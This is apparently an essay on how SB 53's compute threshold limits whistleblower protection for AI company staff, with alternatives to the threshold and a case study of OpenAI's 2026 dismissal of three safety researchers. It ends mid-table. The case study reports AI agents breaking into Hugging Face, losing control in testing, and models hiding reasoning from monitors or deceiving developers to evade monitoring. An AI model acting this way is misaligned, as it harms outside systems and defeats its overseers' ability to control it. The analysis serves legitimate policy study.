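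Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, creates a larger gap. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of such answers takes 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The stronger model may have taken a hundred times as many, but those operations trained a different model, which may belong to a different company. The smaller model will usually be less capable overall, but it may still have the dangerous skill, particularly if somebody chose the training questions to teach it.

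Specialized biology models fall outside SB 53 for another reason. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences isn't a foundation model, because its training data aren't broad and its output isn't general. Training one wouldn't make its developer a frontier developer, even if it took 10^27 operations. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models with little training compute are dangerous and expect other rules to deal with part of that problem, but California's whistleblower law has no such rule.

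This exclusion also affects employees of frontier developers. If the tester's company moved her to a team building a protein-design tool, and she found that the tool could design new toxins, she couldn't rely on SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law. She would have a better argument if the company's chatbot operated the tool and contributed materially to the result, because the chatbot is a foundation model.

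### One test for the employer, another for the danger

The compute threshold determines which employers SB 53's whistleblower rules bind, but it doesn't limit which of their general-purpose models a covered employee can report concerns about. The transparency act is narrower because, under it, a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier model.

The compute threshold can produce strange results. SB 53 can protect a tester at a frontier developer who warns the Attorney General about a small phone model trained with 10^24 operations, but not a tester at a start-up who warns about the company's flagship model, trained with 90 times as many (9 × 10^25).

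The arrangement does help a frontier developer's employees, since they don't have to calculate each model's training compute before they speak. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. A safety employee at OpenAI who foresaw the break-in wouldn't have faced this problem, because her rights depend on whether OpenAI has ever trained a frontier model. She would instead have had to show that the agents posed a catastrophic risk.

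Her colleagues without safety duties are in a weaker position. They can report only violations of law, and the transparency act's main duties concern frontier models. If a company misdescribed its tests of a model below the threshold, a programmer who knew might have no breach of that act to report, unless the company's safety framework promised to cover smaller models. Anthropic's disclosure makes this gap look much wider, because if most of a leading developer's models fall below the threshold, most of its staff have no clear right under SB 53 to correct what the company tells the public about those models.

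In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature declared that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. It also encouraged, but did not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Waiting to cover smaller companies made some sense for the law's expensive duties, but it makes less sense for whistleblower protections, because those companies' employees are the people most likely to know when their models begin to pose that risk.

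### How an employee could find out

A tester at a start-up may not know whether SB 53 covers her employer, because AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough figure would have some downside for Anthropic. Heim and Koessler see an advantage in chip providers being able to verify the total, but a provider would be very unlikely to give a customer's records to one of that customer's employees.

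Public estimates are a poor substitute. The commenter who replied to backslashN had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in their initial training. After McCandlish's statement, he thought that several of them had probably taken fewer than 10^26. If so, his guess for those models was too high by a factor of at least three, even though he had studied the question closely. An employee who relied on it could have believed that a model put her employer far above the threshold when the model was below it.

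An honest mistake about whether her company has crossed the compute threshold could leave the tester without the law's protection. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a danger or a violation. But the rule restricts "a frontier developer," and on its face the reasonable-cause standard doesn't extend to whether the employer is one. So the law would protect her if she had good grounds for a warning that proved wrong about the biology, but not if she was reasonably mistaken about her company's compute, even if the warning itself was right.

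She might ask a judge to interpret the law liberally, as it instructs courts to do. That could help with a vague phrase such as "responsible for," but a judge is much less likely to find that 9 × 10^25 operations meets a threshold of more than 10^26.

Suppose an employee is 80 percent sure that her employer is a frontier developer, 80 percent sure that her job makes her a covered employee, and 80 percent sure that the danger she would report meets the definition of catastrophic risk. If the three are independent, the chance that SB 53 protects her is only about 51 percent, and few people would risk their careers on those odds.

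The legislature considered certainty about coverage mainly from the point of view of companies and regulators. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outside verification could help employees, whose jobs may depend on whether their employer is covered, but these provisions don't mention them. The department must consult only academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

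On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's proposals. The panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is different from the total used to train a model. If the legislature adopted both ideas and kept the present threshold, a contractor at a start-up would still have to guess whether the start-up had crossed it.

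### What each mistake costs

A compute threshold can cover an employer whose models are harmless or leave out one whose models are dangerous.

If the requirements for safety frameworks and risk assessments covered a harmless start-up, it might have to pay specialists to write about risks its model can't create. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a high threshold serves that purpose.

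A ban on retaliation is a much lighter burden on employers. An employer complies mainly by not punishing people for protected reports, and the notice to covered employees can be a single message a year. If the company's models are harmless, its staff will rarely have reasonable cause to report a catastrophe. SB 53 also spares small companies through a revenue threshold, since it requires an anonymous reporting channel and a published safety framework only from developers with over $500 million in revenue. California could protect the start-up's tester without imposing either requirement on her employer.

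Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports a rule that covers more employers. They argue that a crude measure of risk should be paired with low-cost requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which implies that a low-cost requirement can have a low threshold. They also think that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, including tort law, criminal law and other laws that impose liability after the fact. They were discussing the regulation of models, not employment, but a ban on retaliation works in much the same way as those laws, since an employer pays damages only after it has punished somebody.

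Leaving out a dangerous employer can cost far more than covering additional ones. Suppose California extended the ban to 30 more developers, and each spent $50,000 a year on notices, legal advice and occasional disputes, for a total of $1.5 million a year. One of the catastrophes SB 53 describes would cause over $1 billion in property damage, so the extension would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an event by 0.15 percentage points. The number of developers and the cost for each are invented, and nobody knows how much a whistleblower law reduces the chance of a disaster. But the reduction needed is small, even without counting deaths.

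The best defense of a compute threshold is that a clear boundary limits lawsuits. A single retaliation suit could cost a start-up several hundred thousand dollars, a sum that would matter little to OpenAI. An employee about to be fired for poor work might also send the Attorney General a warning so that she could sue later. If the law covers only a handful of companies, investors and managers at all the others know they don't face this risk.

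That is a real drawback, but it is smaller than it sounds. Section 1102.5 already lets employees of any California company sue if their employer punishes them for reporting illegal conduct, so an extension would add only suits by employees punished for reporting dangers that broke no law. Those employees would still need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. The compute threshold is also clear mainly to the company's own engineers. If a case depended on whether an employer had crossed 10^26 operations, the two sides might first spend months arguing over how to count discarded training runs or recalculated results.

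The argument about secrets is similar. The training method may be the most valuable asset of a small company that trains a powerful model cheaply, but a whistleblower can leave that method out of her warning. The threshold can itself put the method at risk, because an employee who sues may have to demand the company's training records to prove that the law applies.

The compute threshold is therefore a reasonable first test for who should publish a safety framework, as long as the legislature keeps it up to date, but a poor test for whose staff may safely warn the government. Updating it could even hurt whistleblowers. The Department of Technology has instructions to keep the term "frontier developer" focused on companies at the frontier, and because the Labor Code borrows that definition, a higher threshold would take protection away from employees at companies that had never crossed it.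 Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, but only for large developers, so its proposal wouldn't help the tester at the start-up.

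## What could replace or supplement the compute threshold?

About three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues advised California not to rely on training compute alone. They thought it might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. SB 53 uses compute alone to determine which employers may not retaliate against their safety staff.

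Bommasani and colleagues think a threshold should follow from the purpose of the rule. Legislators who want to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to keep people from misusing a dangerous ability, they can test models for it, much as federal law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. If they worry about how many people depend on a model, they can count its users. They should also ask how early a company can know that the rule applies to it, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York's experience with an earlier AI rule to warn that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

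They didn't apply this advice to whistleblower protections in particular. But those protections are meant to let officials hear from people who have seen a danger, so the best test covers the people likely to see one.

### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the law should focus on the company instead of its models. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software wouldn't.

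Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a test based on a company's budget to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily, and a company can't escape the test by training more efficiently. As an example of efficient training, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

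SB 53's whistleblower rules already have part of this advantage, because they cover a whole company if it has even one frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. But they admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier.

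For whistleblowers, that objection is decisive. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $70 million, so a start-up could do ten such runs in a year for about $700 million. Its tester would at least know that the law didn't protect her, since employees can usually tell whether their company spends anything like $1 billion a year.

### Revenue

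California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but an amendment replaced that with the same revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

A revenue test misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of federal AI bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole," after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was reportedly worth $32 billion while publishing very little. If such a company had trained a frontier model, SB 53 would protect its staff from retaliation but wouldn't require it to give them an anonymous reporting channel. A revenue test can also cover too many companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures of company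 size can bring in huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risk, adds revenue and spending thresholds to a compute threshold. The bill covers a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer counts as "large" if, over 36 months, it also has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill's text contains no test of what a system can do, although Saxena reported in September 2026 that it would set duties on that basis.

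The bill's $1 billion threshold works out to about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests, so one with no revenue would never qualify, however much it spent. It would still have to publish reports on its models and report incidents.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit or an anonymous reporting system, but it poorly predicts whose staff will discover something dangerous.

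### What a model can do

A capability test would cover any company whose model has dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues find this approach promising but ask which tests are trustworthy enough. They suggest that companies' own safety frameworks, which often specify dangerous levels of ability, could help the industry agree on an answer.

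Ball and Ramakrishnan are more skeptical of a rule that covers companies based on their models' dangerous abilities. Such abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if a company comes under the law only when someone finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. The two would still cautiously consider such a rule for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

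A capability test would be circular in a whistleblower law. If a tester reported that a model can help build a weapon, the company could reply that the law doesn't apply until she proves it. The legislature could avoid this by protecting her if she reasonably believed the model had that ability. But SB 53 already requires reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger. A capability test written this way would mostly repeat that requirement, so California could instead drop the test that decides which employers are covered.

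A company's purpose for a model is easier to establish than the model's abilities. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have covered models designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, as well as general-purpose models. Covering models by purpose would fill a gap in SB 53, which leaves out specialized biology models. But the bill required more than 10^26 operations for both kinds of model, a thousand times the threshold that President Biden's order had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

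### Designation by officials

Legislators could also let an agency name the companies or models that a law covers. The EU's regulators already have this power over models below their compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that the criteria include a model's energy use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Officials can use this power to respond to a new kind of model without waiting for the legislature.

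If whistleblower protection began only when officials designated a model as dangerous, the first person to warn them about it would be unprotected. Officials can designate a model only after they learn about it, and they may learn about it from a tester's warning. A legislature could extend protection back to earlier reports, but the tester would still have to risk her job without knowing whether the agency would designate the model.

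She would also need to know how officials choose. In its policy plan *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria." Closer supervision by legislators would make the choice more accountable but slower. A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Secretary of Energy propose replacing a compute threshold of 10^26, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it.

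### A lower figure and a distillation clause

California could lower its threshold to 10^25 operations and also require a second sign of danger, such as performance close to that of the previous year's best models. This would cover some efficient start-ups without covering every company that trains a medium-sized model.

If the law requires both signs, an employee has to know a secret compute total and also win an argument about which benchmarks count. If either sign is enough, strong public test results could settle whether she is covered. In both cases, the compute figure would still need updating. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' study, supports using thresholds but warns that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete.

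A lower compute threshold wouldn't cover a company that trains a small model on a stronger one's answers, a practice called distillation. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). That version counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the original had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, and the distillation had cost more than $5 million.

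The $5 million minimum would have left out many small firms. At $2 per chip-hour, distilling a model with 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million. Even a firm that spent $6 million would usually have been exempt, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The clause would therefore have covered big companies' smaller models much more often than small companies' models.

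The clause had other weaknesses. A firm that used a competitor's model might not know how many operations had gone into training it. The act also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities," so a company could argue that a model that matched the original only in biology didn't qualify. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed the clause. The removal didn't reduce whistleblower protection for workers in New York, because theirs comes from the state's general law.

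### No threshold

New York and Illinois protect employees who report dangers that break no law, whatever kind of company they work for. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would do nearly the same for AI, since it covers almost any employer in commerce. Employees wouldn't have to find out how much their company spent or how long its chips ran before reporting a danger.

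Without a compute threshold, the law would rely on its definition of danger alone to limit which claims qualify. If that definition is vague, a hospital employee who called the scheduling software dangerous could sue the hospital. New York and Illinois guard against this by requiring a "substantial and specific danger." California's requirement of a catastrophic risk would be stricter, even without the compute threshold.

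### Five employers compared

Suppose a safety employee at each of five companies finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first company is a large laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The second is a start-up that matched last year's best model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the third distilled a strong model with 10^24. The fourth is an independent evaluator that tests other companies' unreleased models. The fifth builds models trained only on biological data.

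The table shows whether each test would cover the employer, on these assumptions:

- The laboratory has more than $500 million in revenue and spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The others are independent companies well below both figures.
- The evaluator trains no models, and the biology company has used fewer than 10^25 operations.
- Last year's best general-purpose models already had the dangerous ability.
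- Computing costs $2 per chip-hour, as before.

| Test | Large laboratory | Start-up | Distilling firm | Evaluator | Biology company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations (SB 53) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Over $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous ability | Yes | Yes | If its model kept the ability | No | If specialized models count |
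| Designation | Once named | Once named | Once named | No | If specialized models count |
| Over 10^25 operations and near last year's best | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act of June 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No threshold (federal bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the evaluator only | Yes |

Replacing the compute threshold with one based on spending or revenue wouldn't help employees at any of the four smaller companies. It would mainly keep a leading laboratory under the law if that laboratory learned to train its best models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which could be worth doing for safety frameworks.

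Employees of outside evaluators are the hardest to protect, because most of the tests for coverage depend on who built or trained a model. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports an amendment to the federal bill that would instead base coverage on who has access to the model. For outside testers, this is the best test in principle, because access lets them see the danger.

The biology company's employee would need a further change in California, because SB 53 counts only dangers from foundation models.

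### California's yearly review

The California Legislature expected its definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to go out of date, so section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code provides for yearly recommendations on them from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

The department must weigh much the same things that Bommasani and colleagues recommend: how early coverage can be known, how simple the threshold is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute can be known early but is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is simple, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes its accounts. A capability test gives its results late. Having no threshold would satisfy all three aims, but the department's instructions require it to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier.

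On the web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited individuals and organizations to comment on the three definitions, and promised to review comments it received before June 1, 2026. It reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, and asked people not to include confidential information. A tester who thought the threshold wrongly excluded her start-up would therefore have had to argue this under her own name and leave out the confidential compute total that proved it.

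The department has posted no draft recommendations on that page. In August 2026, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online register, California Agency Reports, listed the due dates but no completed report.

There will be pressure to raise the threshold. Crowell's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. If that happens, the threshold would no longer distinguish frontier models from others, and the department would have good reason to recommend a higher one.

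Federal law could have a similar effect, because the department must follow a federal definition as far as it fits the purposes of California's act. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute threshold but never lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold because they let companies build equally dangerous models with less compute. *Congress moves at tech pace* sensibly recommends allowing reductions.

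### Whether whistleblowers need their own definition

Section 22757.14 calls for changes "for the purposes of this chapter," meaning the transparency act, but a new definition of a frontier developer would also apply to the whistleblower rules that rely on it. If the legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 so that fewer companies had to publish reports, the large laboratory's tester could lose her protection even though her job and the model had not changed.

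There are two good arguments for keeping one definition. A company would have to work out only once whether SB 53 applied to it. And one thing covered employees may report is a breach of the transparency act, which only a frontier developer can commit. But the second argument doesn't apply to reports of danger, because a smaller company can create a catastrophic risk even if it has no duties under that act.

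SB 53 already partly separates its whistleblower rules from its safety rules, since each set has its own definition of catastrophic risk. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act went further. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would have required only developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but its ban on retaliation applied to "AI companies" in general. When the sponsors turned the draft's safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, they left out the whistleblower section.

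New York's RAISE Act shows why separate definitions can be useful. It exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Exempting a university from writing a corporate safety framework may be reasonable, but a researcher there who discovers that a model can help make a weapon needs protection as much as a company's tester does.

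California should give its whistleblower rules their own definition of who is covered. The ban on retaliation could apply to any employer whose staff develop, modify or test general-purpose AI models or specialized biology models. The anonymous channel and other administrative duties could keep their present thresholds. The legislature would also have to rewrite the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk, because it refers to a frontier developer's activities and to foundation models. A separate rule would have to bar developers from retaliating against outside evaluators who test their models.

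If the legislature won't go that far, it could at least provide that raising the compute threshold never removes protection from employees who already have it. That wouldn't help the start-up's tester, but it would let the state update its rules for companies without weakening protection for the large laboratory's staff.

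## Would the law have protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026?

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext. SB 53 was already in force, but whether it would have helped them depends on facts that are mostly still private.

### What is undisputed

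After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact and that Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs.

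All three had been outspoken. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on how people can check what a model is planning by reading its written reasoning. Over the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Wang had signed a letter from AI company staff calling for slower development.

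On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

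OpenAI said Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals, and Wang says the company gave her a different reason. Some headlines, such as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, oversimplify by attributing all three dismissals to Signal messages.

### The two accounts

On October 9, OpenAI published a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The leaders refer to "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own account, and say the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

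OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal, and a company that expects a lawsuit has another reason to say little. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

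Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the company actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it. The researchers' joint letter, quoted by Financial Express, says he checked with his managers throughout.

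Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department nearly a year earlier to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, but OpenAI has not explained what it did object to.

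All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

Both sides may be sincere. Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation," carried out by tired and paranoid people after a hard summer.

### The letter and the political reaction

The researchers published their four-page letter on October 8. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety staff talk to outside experts under clear rules. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had coordinated their outside communication with "board members and the C-suite."

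OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. But later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, so it had not cut off the evaluators, though the three had feared it would. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

When the dismissals were first reported, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Neither side had explained itself yet. On October 29 he led a letter from twenty House Democrats asking OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The letter also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. It requested answers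 by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also raised two employees' warnings about lax supervision of model tests, made months before the Hugging Face break-in. The article doesn't identify the two employees, and they may not have been among the three.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and focuses on how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

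The lawsuit is unlikely to establish why the researchers lost their jobs. None of them appears to have sued or reached a settlement, though private arbitration or a confidential agreement might not be publicly known. Without sworn evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated, but they can work out what each researcher would have to prove.

### Was OpenAI covered, and were they?

OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused it of breaking that law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the model had not shown the long-range autonomy that would have required extra safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. This reply suggests that OpenAI thinks the law covers it, because otherwise it could simply have said that the law didn't apply.

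OpenAI is also a large frontier developer under the law. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cites Sam Altman's forecast that the company's annualized revenue would pass $20 billion in 2025, 40 times the law's revenue threshold. OpenAI's staff can therefore also report breaches of the company's safety framework.

Korbak and Balesni have a strong claim to be covered employees. Both worked on keeping models open to monitoring, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a critical safety incident. Wang's claim is less certain because OpenAI could argue that a program manager coordinates other people's work and isn't responsible for any risk herself. She could reply that the statute includes "managing" risk, and a judge would want to know what work she did each day.

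### Did they report something the law protects?

This is probably the hardest step for the researchers. A model whose reasoning nobody can read could more easily evade its developer's control, which SB 53 lists as a catastrophic risk. But their report must reveal a specific and substantial danger from OpenAI's own activities, on the catastrophic scale the law requires.

A proposal that the whole industry avoid a certain design looks more like policy advice than a report of danger. The researchers would have a much stronger case if one of them had told a manager that a particular model, already running in tests, could attack computer systems without its monitors noticing. After July, OpenAI could hardly have called that scenario far-fetched. The Attorney General alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the case depends on what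 the researchers knew when they spoke, and the public hasn't seen their messages.

They could instead have reported a violation. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. California's law doesn't require developers to give evaluators any particular access, but a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Korbak's warning would therefore count as reporting a violation if he had good grounds to think OpenAI was breaking its framework or misleading the public about it. A complaint that the investigation should have been more thorough probably wouldn't count.

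### Did they tell the right people?

Balesni's managers are on SB 53's list of recipients because they had authority over him. Pachocki probably is too, so even a message in a busy chat channel might qualify. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a member of OpenAI's board, who is less certain to count as a recipient because directors normally exercise their authority together, and a single director may not have authority over a particular researcher.

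SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients. OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to work with it, but the statute makes no exception for an evaluator the company chose. It doesn't protect posts on X or open letters to the public either. If one of the three researchers had been The Information's source, which they all deny, SB 53 wouldn't have protected that disclosure.

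### If there were two reasons

If Balesni could prove that he gave his manager a qualifying warning in August, he would then have to show that it was a contributing factor in his dismissal. He could point out that OpenAI dismissed him within about two months, at the same hour as two other critics, and gave him no written explanation.

OpenAI could answer that it had long tolerated their criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. On this view, the leak investigation was the new factor in September.

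But the investigation might help Balesni's case. The leaked story was about the subject he and Korbak had been most vocal about inside the company. If security staff suspected them because of their internal warnings, a judge could find that the warnings contributed to the dismissals, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to punish them. OpenAI would have a good reply if, as Balesni says, its investigators suspected Greenblatt. They could then have examined people's phones because those people had talked to Greenblatt, regardless of what they had told their managers.

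If Balesni succeeded at this first step, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company would have to identify the information and the rule, rather than rely on a statement about trust, and show that it would have treated a less critical employee the same way. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If other OpenAI engineers used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, that part of the company's case would be weak. But if OpenAI produced a message in which Balesni sent Greenblatt the design of an unreleased model, the company would probably win, even if his warnings were justified.

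Each researcher would have to win separately. A convincing explanation of Balesni's messages would do nothing to justify dismissing Wang over an email.

SB 53 doesn't protect conversations with evaluators such as METR, which is a particular problem for Korbak. If everything he says about his last meeting is true, OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. That may be unfair, but an employer can generally dismiss an at-will employee for an unfair reason. To win, Korbak would have to prove that his warnings to managers also contributed to his dismissal. It could help him that the official explanation is weak, since companies seldom dismiss people for doing the work they assigned them.

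A claim would also be hard to win under Balesni's kinder explanation. An employer that dismisses someone it honestly mistakes for a leaker hasn't punished him for a protected report, unless the report caused its suspicion.

### Under the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still pending, so it gives the three researchers no rights now. If it had been law in October, Wang would have found it easier to claim protection, because the bill covers employees whatever their duties. None of the three would have had to show that 50 people might be hurt.

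The researchers would have had to show reasonable grounds for believing that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. OpenAI would have pointed to its published research on monitoring and its report on Astra's safety. The researchers could have replied that OpenAI needed to avoid designs that make the problem worse, not just study it. The two-step burden of proof would have been much the same as California's. The researchers would probably have had 90 days, until about December 30, to complain to the Labor Department.

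This bill would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR either. Even the proposed amendment for outside evaluators wouldn't clearly help him, because it is meant to protect METR staff who make a report, not an OpenAI employee who confides in them.

Legislators could fix this by adding any evaluator the developer has engaged to the list of people who may receive a report. Companies would object that an evaluator may also work with their competitors, and that a leaked model design could be very valuable. Anthropic found a sensible compromise in October, when it announced that METR staff would get access much like its employees' and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. If OpenAI had given Korbak a similar written rule, he would have known what he could say, and the company would have had to identify what he said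 that broke it.

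## What evidence is there that whistleblower protections work?

Nobody has yet measured whether whistleblower laws help the staff of AI developers, because SB 53 is less than a year old and the federal bill hasn't passed. The evidence comes from other industries, and it shows more about how whistleblowers fare than about whether a law helped them.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI, so they studied how people in other fields came to speak up. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, excluding any from before 1970. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer,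 the wrongdoing and what followed. They left a question open when their sources didn't settle it, so many of the results are ranges.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
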